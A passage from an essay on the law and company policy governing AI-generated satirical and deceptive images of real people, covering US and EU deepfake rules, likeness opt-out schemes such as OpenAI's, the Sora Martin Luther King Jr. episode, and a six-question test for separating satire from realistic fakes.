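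On 30 September the bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. He had voted for the bill in committee but was now worried about free speech, including whether it would apply to satire from The Onion or the AI pictures that President Trump posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn said that the bill did not threaten free speech, and her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

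Cruz objects partly to the bill's incentives. A host that risks liability for leaving a picture up, and loses nothing by deleting it, will delete many parodies even if the statute exempts parody. The bill is not law, but an opt-out system that can distinguish a licensed advertisement from a political cartoon would help a company prepare for it.

### Intimate images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the main federal statute already in force on deepfakes. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones that a reasonable person could not tell from real photographs. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images, and known copies of them, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)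 tells victims how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America.

The Act has little effect on satire, since a cartoon of a senator in his underwear is distinguishable from a photograph. A user who generates a sexually explicit deepfake and never publishes it has not committed the federal offence either. But Munshi reports that by September 2025, 46 states regulated the creation of some of these deepfakes.

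Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick, a critic of Grok's record, argued at Techdirt that the company had a good case because the ban was far too broad. Whatever the court decides, a generator has no legal reason to offer nudified pictures, since hardly any state protects them and they may violate different laws in different states.

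### California's election laws and the cost of a label

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, which he labelled a parody. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom said that such manipulation should be illegal and in September signed two bills. AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive election content, and AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who posted or reposted it. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

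Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, and declined to rule on the free speech arguments (Ballotpedia, *AI deepfake policy in California*). California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him (MediaPost, *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). His decision on AB 2839 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025) is more useful to anyone writing a rule about satire.

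Much like other rules on this subject, AB 2839 covered digitally altered material that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threatened it, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But a law that restricts political speech based on its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found that AB 2839 did not.

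The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. Almost anyone who received a video could sue over it, even if it hadn't harmed them. The law also covered material that was merely likely to do damage, whereas defamation and fraud cases normally require an actual injury. He suggested that California could instead rely on defamation and fraud claims, write a narrower law against lies about when and where to vote, or answer false pictures with fact-checking, though the state's own expert thought fact-checking was too slow.

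California argued that the law didn't threaten satire, because a parody doesn't pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez rejected this because ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had earlier conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video, even though it had prompted the lawsuit. Mendez took this as evidence that the law was too vague. An AI company could test a policy before publishing it by showing the people who will enforce it the best-known disputed image and asking whether the policy covers it.

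The law did exempt satire that carried a label. According to the same court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen, and on many of the videos it would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size requirement, but he found that this would make the law even stranger, because it would require labels on jokes but not on humourless attempts to deceive. The law did ban the worst of those attempts outright, but his point still applies to a generator that labels its cartoons "SATIRE" and leaves realistic fakes unmarked.

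The ruling came from a trial court, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Montana reached a similar view in September 2026, finding that the state's disclaimer requirement for negative political ads with AI content was probably unconstitutional. According to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Congress has set no rules for AI in elections, and the states have not settled on common ones. A company that tried to obey every state's election law would end up with a very strict policy, based partly on laws that courts may strike down.

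California has so far had more success with labels that viewers don't see. Its AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the images they make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking where an image came from. Because the visible label is optional for users, satirists don't have to label their jokes. The law also does less for viewers than a mandatory visible label would, because they need software to find the hidden disclosure. Most chatbots don't check for it, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

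### Europe's lighter duty for satire

The European Union's disclosure duty is lighter for satire. Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires professional users of AI to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. If the image is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they need only disclose that the work contains a deep fake, in a way that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. A credit beside a cartoon might be enough, whereas California sought to require text as large as any other on the screen. Someone posting a joke in a purely personal capacity has no duty under this article.

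The lighter duty covers only work that is "evidently" satirical, so the ordinary duty applies to a photorealistic parody if its satire would not be evident to a stranger, whatever its maker intended. The Commission also tends to favor the ordinary duty for deep fakes that are both informative and creative. An American court would probably find even the lighter duty suspect if a government imposed it on a political cartoonist, since Mendez objected to singling out satire as well as to the size of the label.

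Article 50(2) separately requires providers of image generators to mark their output, satirical or not, in a form that machines can detect. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply with both duties. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Masnick argued at Techdirt in August 2026 that the marking rule addresses a threat that never really materialised, and that a mark shows only whether someone used AI. He was writing about text, but the point also applies to pictures, since an honest cartoon and a forged press photograph would carry the same mark. He also described how a European rule can affect people everywhere. Anthropic put its text watermark on output worldwide, saying it had no durable way to limit the watermark to users in the EU, though Masnick doubted this explanation.

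A disclosed deep fake can still be unlawful. Defamation, privacy and image rights are mostly matters for each member state, within limits set by the European Court of Human Rights. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), that court reviewed a ban by Austrian judges on exhibiting a painting that showed an Austrian politician and other public figures naked in sexual poses, with heads taken from newspaper photographs. It found that the ban violated freedom of expression, because the painting was obviously caricature and satire naturally exaggerates and provokes. The vote was four to three, so calling such a picture satire won't necessarily protect it in Europe.

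Denmark has proposed one of the strongest likeness rights in Europe. Its government's 2025 draft would let people object to realistic digital imitations of themselves that others share without consent, and would protect them for 50 years after death. It exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The draft targets sharing, so it would mostly affect users and hosts. Exempting satire by default, with an exception for a specific, serious harm, is a sensible structure, but a company should check the text that Denmark's parliament finally adopts before basing a rule on it.

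### Where officials must approve the picture first

In September 2026, the United Arab Emirates' National Media Authority warned against using AI to generate images or videos of national symbols or public figures without prior official approval (Ata, 2026, *UAE warns against AI-generated images of national symbols, public figures without approval*). The authority based the warning on media rules that require respect for the system of government and prohibit false or misleading material.

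The American and European laws on satire mostly apply once someone has published a picture, while the UAE's warning covers making it. The warning mentioned no exception for satire, and one would make little sense where officials decide beforehand which pictures of public figures people may make, since few governments will approve pictures that mock their leaders. A company with users in the UAE can apply the restriction there, accept the legal risk, or withdraw the feature in that country. If it applies the restriction everywhere for simplicity, it also limits satire by users in other countries.

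### The four requests under American and European law

**The image of the president as a toddler** is lawful in the United States and should be in most of Europe, though a few European countries still have special laws against insulting a head of state. It makes no factual claim, so it easily passes the *Falwell* test. If somebody sells prints, the exaggeration also helps under the transformative-use test. The image isn't a deep fake under the AI Act because nobody would think it authentic, but the Act still requires the generator to add a hidden mark.

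**The cash envelope** is the only one of the four that clearly exposes the user to a lawsuit. Someone who invents a photograph of a bribe and posts it as real knows it is false, and that knowledge is normally the hardest thing for a public figure to prove. An earlier conviction for taking that bribe would probably defeat a defamation claim. In Europe, a professional user would have to disclose that the picture is artificial, and the candidate could still sue under national law. Legal remedies mostly come after publication, when the election may be over. The company running the generator can act earlier, and I would not expect a careful one to wait for a court.

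**An image of Lincoln with a phone** is lawful nearly everywhere. Lincoln died in 1865, so he can't be defamed, and any fixed term of publicity rights has expired. European disclosure rules probably don't apply as long as the phone is plainly visible.

**The King photograph** is probably lawful to make in the United States, and usually lawful to post. King has no defamation claim, Georgia's right of publicity mainly covers commercial exploitation, and *Alvarez* protects many falsehoods that injure nobody in particular. Selling the picture to a museum as a genuine print would be fraud. In Europe, Article 50(4) would require a professional user to disclose that the picture is AI-generated, with a lighter duty if the work is evidently fictional, but it would not apply to a private hoaxer. Denmark's draft would not help King's family, because he died too long ago, in 1968.

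A company may refuse all four. The First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI is probably free to restrict what people make with its products, as Munshi observes. Hosts have somewhat less freedom in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires them to state their restrictions clearly and to apply them with regard for users' freedom of expression.

A company may choose to block an image, but American officials may not force it to. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce private businesses into suppressing speech the officials dislike. If the president's staff threatened to investigate a company unless its generator blocked the toddler cartoon, the threat would probably be unconstitutional, even though the company could have blocked the cartoon on its own initiative.

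## Whose permission is needed, and who can veto a picture

Companies have tried four rules for pictures of real people: users need nobody's permission, the person shown can opt out, the person shown must opt in, or a dead person's representatives can ask for a block. OpenAI has used all four.

### Four rules on permission

Google's Gemini app comes closest to requiring no permission. Someone who objects to a picture can only complain afterwards, through a form, and Google automatically rejects the complaint if its system finds that a Google tool did not make the picture. Complainants must be adults, so a fourteen-year-old can't use the form against classmates who made pictures of her. Even a successful complaint counts only against the user responsible, and Google mentions no block on other users making the same picture.

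OpenAI's opt-out list is meant to stop pictures of the people on it from being made at all. Joanne Jang described the list as open to anyone the models can depict, although OpenAI offers the form on its policy page only to "public figures". The block seems to cover every scene, because OpenAI does not distinguish on that page between cartoons and photographs, or between a scene of bribery and a birthday party.

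OpenAI has not explained whether it enforces the list by matching names or faces. Blocking a name is easy, but users can get round it with a description or an uploaded photograph, and it also affects other people with the same name. Matching faces avoids these problems, but it requires the company to store facial data on the people who asked not to be depicted, and it will sometimes block a lookalike.

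When the list appeared in March 2025, Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether public figures would rush to join it. Two weeks later, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know that they could. OpenAI's September 2026 safety document for Images 2.5 doesn't mention the list, so it's unclear how much the company still relies on it.

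Meta's Muse Image feature identified people by their Instagram accounts, which avoided the problem of matching names and faces. A user typed the handle of a public account, and the model drew on that account's posts unless the holder had switched off a setting. Opting out protected only the account's own posts, so a picture of the same person on a friend's account was still available. It also did not remove images users had already made, according to Android Authority. Meta (2026) admitted after three days that the feature had "missed the mark".

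OpenAI's video app Sora required living people to opt in. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that users made a "cameo", later renamed a "character", by filming themselves from several angles and recording themselves speaking. They then chose who could use the cameo. According to OpenAI, they could withdraw permission at any time and could see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. They could also turn on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

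These controls protect the person depicted but hinder satire, which consists largely of putting people in embarrassing situations. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul agreed to appear, and Sora users showed him causing a scene on an aeroplane and being stopped by police over an invented hit-and-run, but few presidents would agree to such treatment. The talent agency CAA wants "clear, documented consent" before any use of a person's name or likeness (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). That is a reasonable demand for an actor's face in an advertisement, but applying it to heads of government would end AI caricature of them.

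The dead can't opt in or out, so some companies listen to whoever manages their legacy. But heirs may not want what the dead person wanted. Greta Garbo spent most of her last fifty years avoiding interviews and photographers. In September 2026, a Swedish bearing manufacturer released a 99-second advertisement starring an AI version of her, with her family's approval. SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026) reports that her great-nephew, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, would not rule out a film role next.

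### The Martin Luther King Jr. videos

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it tried to block videos of living people who had not made a cameo, but it had not specified a policy on the dead, CBS News noted. Users were soon making videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur, Robin Williams and others, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some of the videos of Martin Luther King Jr. were vicious. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* describes one of him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and another of him wrestling Malcolm X.

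Robin Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Bernice King, Martin Luther King Jr.'s youngest child, replied, "I concur concerning my father. Please stop," as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes*. She then contacted OpenAI on behalf of his estate. On 16 October, the company and the estate jointly announced that OpenAI had paused all depictions of King in Sora while it strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". Representatives of other people's estates could also ask OpenAI not to use those people's likenesses.

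TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reproduces most of the statement, in which OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" over how others use their likeness. Under that rule, the free speech interests seem to count only until a family objects.

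The statement didn't make clear who counted as a public or historical figure, or whether OpenAI would decide each request separately, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. OpenAI had no formal process for estates at the time, according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. The company also didn't explain what it would do if relatives disagreed, or whether the policy covered still pictures in ChatGPT. Although King had been dead for 57 years, a spokeswoman limited estate requests to public figures who were "recently deceased", according to TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*.

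Bernice King argued that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". American law protects much foolish speech, including the parody of Jerry Falwell, but it doesn't oblige a company to produce it. She made a better argument in remarks quoted by The Source, that her father was "not an elected official". Ridiculing an office-holder can be a check on power, but a video of Martin Luther King making monkey noises criticises nothing he did and repeats an old racist insult. He did lead a national movement, though, and people have good reasons to depict him, sometimes unflatteringly.

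A rule against racist abuse could have stopped the worst videos without giving anyone a veto. Sora had filters to block such abuse, and in tests before launch they caught 96.8% of the hateful and extremist videos that OpenAI deliberately tried to make it produce. The King videos got through anyway, so his family had reason not to rely on filters. Still, the pause was much broader than the problem because it also stopped a teacher from showing King at the Lincoln Memorial. Meanwhile, videos of Michael Jackson and the television painter Bob Ross stayed on the platform.

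### When a president wants to opt out

The main objection to an opt-out list open to everyone is that its main beneficiaries are the people who need it least. A head of state can use it to stop caricatures, while someone without an estate or an adviser may never learn that it exists. Jang wanted the policy to apply "fairly and equally to everyone", but the effects of a universal opt-out vary greatly from person to person. The large agencies CAA and UTA opted their clients out of Sora 2 within two weeks of its launch, while a nurse or a minor local celebrity has nobody to do that for them.

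Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* raises the danger of political pressure, arguing that President Trump may have more power over AI companies than he had over ABC, which had suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show a month earlier. It imagines a future in which half the generators mock only Democrats and the other half show no real people. An official who threatened a company to get a cartoon blocked would probably be breaking the law. If the company had an opt-out list, he could get the cartoon blocked under the company's own rule without threatening anyone. A politician would need to submit only one form to use OpenAI's list this way, though there is little sign that any have done so.

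A defender of the broad veto can reply that satirists are free to use another generator or draw the picture themselves. This is true, and it makes one company's list much less serious than a government ban. But the reply is less convincing if all the large companies adopt the same list, and many people use a generator because they can't draw.

A better reply is to limit the veto to certain kinds of image, such as photorealistic ones. A president could then block realistic pictures of himself but not the toddler cartoon. In August 2026, tong-118, a user of OpenAI's forum, asked the company on similar grounds in *Feature Request* to distinguish traditional fine art from photorealistic pictures of public figures. Under such a rule, people could still veto parodies that have to look like photographs to work.

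A veto limited to sexual images would achieve little, because a generator should refuse to make those of a real person even if the person hasn't objected. Limiting it to commercial images makes more sense and fits the law on publicity rights, which in some states continue after death. But the company can seldom tell whether a user plans to sell the picture, for example on mugs, so it would have to rely mostly on its terms of use and on complaints.

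Another option is to deny office-holders a veto over pictures of their public conduct. That would bring back some of the judgement about status that Jang hoped to avoid, but whether someone holds office is on the public record and much easier to check than their importance. The company would still have to decide whether unelected advisers, major donors and presidents' relatives get a veto. Candidates should lose the veto too, since voters most need to hear criticism of them before the election. The company would also have to interpret "public conduct". The toddler cartoon is about how a president governs, but a picture of him weeping at a family funeral probably isn't.

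I would combine the two limits. The list would cover only photorealistic images, and office-holders and candidates couldn't use it to block pictures of their public conduct. A separate rule against deceptive pictures should still block the cash envelope picture, whether or not the candidate has joined the list. The list would then mostly serve actors, musicians and athletes who don't want realistic pictures of themselves in circulation. Many of them want more protection than they have. On 30 November 2026, The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported that Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors had demanded urgent action on deepfakes.

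### Private people

An opt-out list that only blocks names does almost nothing to protect private people, because the danger to them comes from uploaded photographs. While Muse Image was available, a CNET reporter used it to put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. The picture was harmless, but people can't object to pictures they don't know about, and the colleague didn't know about this one until someone told her.

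Satire gives little reason to depict private people without their consent. They hold no public power and usually have no public conduct to criticise. Strangers won't recognise them, so only classmates, neighbours and colleagues will get the joke, and those are the people best placed to make the depicted person's life miserable. An invented president is a poor substitute for the real one, but if the target is a practice, such as landlords neglecting repairs, an invented landlord will do just as well.

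Permission should therefore be the default for private people, although a generator usually has only the user's word that it was given. OpenAI took users' word for photographs of friends and family in Sora, but it applied stricter limits to videos made from these photographs than to videos made with characters, and watermarked them whenever users shared them. This is a sensible compromise. A company can take a user's word when the picture is for a friend's birthday card, and still refuse sexual or humiliating pictures whatever the user says.

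Some private people enter public life briefly. A cartoon showing a woman who campaigns against a dam chained to a bulldozer is fair comment on her campaign, and she shouldn't be able to veto it. But the generator may have no information about her or the dam. If neither the request nor a quick search shows that she has taken a public role, it should treat her as private. This will occasionally block a legitimate cartoon, though the person who wanted it can still draw it by hand.

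### What each rule would block

In the table, each permission rule applies on its own, without a separate rule against deception. The assumptions are that only the living can join the opt-out list and that the opt-in rule covers everyone, including the dead.

| | A. Toddler president | B. Cash envelope | C. Lincoln's phone | D. King and governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No permission needed** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
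| **Opt-out list** | Blocked if he joins | Blocked if she joins | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Opt-in likeness** | Blocked unless he agrees | Blocked unless she agrees | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Estate request** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in practice | Blocked if either man's estate asks |

None of these rules reliably separates the toddler cartoon from the fake bribe photograph. An opt-out list could well produce the worst outcome. If the president joins it and the candidate has never heard of it, the generator will refuse to make the cartoon but will make the false news photograph.

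Lincoln's last undisputed descendant died in 1985, so probably nobody can make an estate request for him. A strict opt-in rule would block pictures of him, and of nearly everyone else in history, for the same reason. Sora's rule avoided this by exempting the dead, which also made the King videos possible.

King's estate could veto the picture of him with the governor, but the same veto would also stop a charcoal drawing of the scene and an accurate picture of King's real speeches. The governor's heirs might be delighted with the fake, since it makes him look like a friend of the civil rights movement. Even if both families approved, the "1963 press photograph" would still show a meeting that never happened, and their permission would not settle whether it misleads people about the past.

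## Telling satire from deceptive realism

Permission settles who may object to a picture, but strangers may still believe it. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, has to judge that risk from the picture itself. Six questions cover most of what matters, in this order:

1. Could the scene have happened?
2. Does it look like a photograph or a document?
3. Does anything inside the image show that someone invented it?
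4. Does it allege a specific discreditable fact?
5. Does it comment on the person's public conduct?
6. Would it still read as a joke once copied without its caption?

A picture is deceptive if the scene could have happened, it looks like a photograph, and nothing in it shows that someone invented it. What the picture alleges then affects how much harm it can do. Comment on public conduct is a good reason to allow a cartoon that its subject hates, but it doesn't make a fake photograph less deceptive. As a final check on the other answers, the reviewer imagines the picture without its caption, because they have read the prompt and already know it is a joke.

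### Whether viewers would believe it

Plausibility is a sensible place to start because viewers rely on it. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) describes an experiment with 601 Americans in July 2022. Each participant watched either a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, or one of three fakes made from the same footage. In the plausible fake, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. In the two implausible fakes, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. The researchers then asked participants for their thoughts on the video, without hinting that it might be fake. Of those who saw the plausible fake, 69.6% accepted it as authentic and 3.7% were sure it wasn't. Of those who saw an implausible fake, 38.5% accepted it as authentic.

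More than a third is still a lot of people, so a reviewer shouldn't approve a realistic picture just because the event is unlikely. The main reason people gave for doubting the implausible videos was that the words didn't fit Pelosi's known views. That clue helps only viewers who know the person's views, and few would know those of an obscure state legislator.

Whether the picture looks like a photograph matters because most people can't reliably tell a good fake from a real one. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort images into real and AI-made in an online test, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though they knew some of the images were fake. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images and didn't test politicians, whose faces people know better, so the figure may not hold for a picture of a president.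 On the other hand, people scrolling through a news feed aren't looking for fakes, so they may miss more of them.

The same question applies to documents, because the words in a picture can deceive as well as the faces. In October 2026 an X user posted a picture of Benjamin Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard plan involving "SPAIN", called it a "leaked photo", and asked Grok to explain his "master plan". The user may well have been joking. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) reports that the image carried OpenAI's watermark and that no established news outlet had reported on such a photo. A request for a prime minister beside a whiteboard is harmless in itself, so the reviewer has to read the text on the board to judge whether the picture could deceive.

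A visible sign that the scene is invented can keep a realistic picture from deceiving people, and if the sign is inside the image, it stays there when someone copies the picture. The best sign is one that nobody can remove without also removing the accusation. For example, a photorealistic image might show a senator handing the keys of the Capitol to a lobbyist forty feet tall. If someone crops out the lobbyist, the image shows only a senator holding some keys. A label in the corner is much weaker because cropping it out leaves the accusation intact. Accidental flaws such as garbled lettering shouldn't count as signs, since many viewers miss them and better generators won't make them.

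The wording of a label probably matters too. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Ohio State News) reports that people were less likely to believe or share stories labelled as satire. By contrast, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. Both results concern written material, but the difference makes sense because "satire" means a claim is untrue, while "AI-generated" describes only how it was produced.

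### What the picture alleges

A fake photograph of a bribe is worse than a fake photograph of a handshake because people who believe it will think they have learned of a crime. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandals on 2,085 people and found that videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed reputations, while text-only fakes did not. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) is less alarming, finding that people consider deepfakes about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. Both findings could be right, since a viewer can think worse of a politician because of a video she only half believes.

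The paper with the less alarming result also found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure of their own party in a scandal. Realistic fakes may therefore do a second kind of harm. The more of them people have seen, the easier it could be for a candidate caught taking a bribe in a real photograph to claim it is fake.

Asking only whether an image implies something discreditable misses fakes that flatter their subject. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that, during the 2026 primary for Texas's U.S. Senate seat, Jasmine Crockett's campaign wouldn't answer directly when reporters asked whether an ad's image of her with a massive crowd was AI-generated. Voters may take a large crowd as evidence of support.

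Satire deserves protection mainly because it comments on public conduct. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 a Republican super PAC ran AI videos of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments, to mock his reported campaign spending on hair and makeup. That spending is a fair target. But almost every political fake touches some public issue, as the cash envelope touches corruption, so commenting on public conduct can't excuse a picture that will deceive people.

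A picture may be harmless even if it comments on nothing. A film star riding a giant duck isn't really satire, but there is no reason to refuse it. Asking whether a picture comments on anything is most useful for unkind pictures that deceive nobody, because a reviewer has to decide whether the unkindness has a point.

### The picture without its caption

People mistook satire for news long before image generators existed. Every two weeks for six months, researchers writing in Ohio State News picked ten of the most widely shared fake political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether they believed claims from those stories. Of the 120 falsehoods, 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site. For eight of those 23, at least 15% of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, and almost one in eight was certain that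 the White House counselor Kellyanne Conway had questioned the value of the rule of law.

That survey dates from 2019, but it is still useful here because participants judged the claim alone, without the site's name or the sillier details further down the page. This is roughly how people come across a copied picture. No comparable experiment seems to have measured yet how many people take AI-made satirical pictures of politicians for fact. The Pelosi study comes closest, but its videos weren't jokes.

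A picture can also remain recognizable as a joke when copied and still deceive people. In October 2026, an Instagram account with about one million followers and a blue verification badge posted a picture of the actress Mia Goth in a T-shirt reading "MY EX IS MY BIGGEST FAN". News had broken days earlier that she had filed for divorce from Shia LaBeouf. The account called itself a fan page, according to The News International's *Mia Goth’s rep address viral 'my ex is my biggest fan' image* (2026), but several outlets reported on the photo as if it were real. Goth has no social media accounts. Her representatives had filed several complaints with Instagram, according to The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth*.

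Everyone who saw the T-shirt understood that it was a joke, but they thought it was Goth's joke, and that she was publicly mocking her husband in the week she left him. The reviewer should therefore ask whose joke a stranger would think it was. If a stranger would attribute it to the person in the picture, the humour doesn't stop the image from deceiving people, and may make the fake more believable, because celebrities do wear shirts like that.

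The answers to the other questions also count against the picture. The scene was plausible, it looked like a photograph, and nothing in the image suggested it was invented. The alleged fact was only mildly discreditable, but a divorce is hardly public conduct. If the user had asked for a cartoon of Goth in the same shirt, few outlets would have reported it as news, though a generator might still reasonably decline a request for a joke about someone's divorce.

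### Politicians in scenes that never happened

Sources disagree about how realistic Andrew Cuomo's AI-generated advertisement of himself looks. Columbia Journalism Review describes its scenes, which include Cuomo driving a subway train and trading on the New York Stock Exchange, as immediately recognisable as AI to anyone who spends time online. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classes it as realistic. A former governor could have driven a subway train for the cameras, so the main sign that the scene is invented is a glossy look that only some viewers recognise. The advertisement is still easy to approve on other grounds, because it alleges nothing discreditable and Cuomo made it about himself. Wack and colleagues report that his team also released realistic fakes that smeared his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. A glossy look would be far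 from enough to show viewers that those were invented.

Most of Gavin Newsom's parodies are easier to recognize as satire. Dale considers much of Newsom's AI material clearly fake and satirical, and nobody is likely to mistake the cartoonishly oafish JD Vance in one parody for news footage. But another Newsom video shows Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, and a single realistic frame from it would look like a photograph of an arrest. That frame is unlikely to fool viewers, mainly because they would have heard if the police had arrested the president. They would not have that reason to doubt the same picture of a county commissioner, so a reviewer should treat it as a fake news photograph.

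The most instructive videos come from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, because they mix real words with invented pictures. During the government shutdown of October 2025, it released one in which the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeatedly says "Every day gets better for us" and grins. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) reports that the words were real. The committee defended the video by saying that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words" and that video let voters see and hear them. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) pointed out that the advertisement ended with an AI-generated close-up of a wide grin. Although the quotation was accurate, the grin falsely suggested to voters that he was enjoying himself.

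In early 2026 the NRSC released an 85-second video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, appearing to read out his old tweets. The tweets were real, but the NRSC's published transcript also has him admiring them between readings, with comments such as "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher". There is no evidence that he ever made these comments. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told CNN that it had only "visualized" his real words, but the source had no comment on the additions.

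This video contains more signs of invention than most. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading". The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* describes tweets that cover Talarico's mouth, a hollow voice that repeats phrases such as "white men", and a well-known meme scream near the end. The words "AI GENERATED" are on screen almost throughout, but in small, mostly faint type. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, told CNN that he didn't notice them when he first looked at the video. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* calls the label "all but invisible".

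A still from the video would lose the narrator, the echo and the scream, so it would look like a candidate talking to the camera beside one of his tweets. An image generator asked for that still should refuse to make it photorealistic. It could instead draw a cartoon Talarico reading the same tweets, which would make the committee's point about his record without inventing footage of him.

Other campaigns have gone further and invented the words as well. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video by Mike Collins's campaign in which Ossoff appears to admit voting to keep the government shut down and adds, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The line is recognisably a joke, but as with Goth's T-shirt, a viewer could easily think that the person shown had made it.

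In early December 2026, pictures circulated of Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course. Posts identified her as his assistant, Natalie Harp. The pictures weren't satire by any reasonable test, because they showed something possible, looked like photographs and contained no joke. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that two online detectors rated them as real, with one rating them "93% real". A more reliable check found an invisible watermark showing that someone had used OpenAI's tools.

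Even the watermark didn't prove that the pictures were fake. Congressman Ro Khanna had recently posted a photo with the same kind of mark, which he said was there because he had used AI to hide some family pictures in it. Novak concluded that the kissing pictures were "almost certainly fake", partly because no reliable source had other evidence of the kiss. The lettering on Trump's hat was also garbled in some versions, but few people would notice that because the kiss draws their attention.

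The woman didn't look much like Harp. Novak suspects that generators were trained on too few pictures of her, but the prompt may not have included her name. Someone could have asked for Trump kissing an unnamed woman and added Harp's name when posting the result. No list of names would stop that, but a reviewer asking the six questions would have refused the picture before anyone attached a name to the woman.

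### Whether to limit realism only

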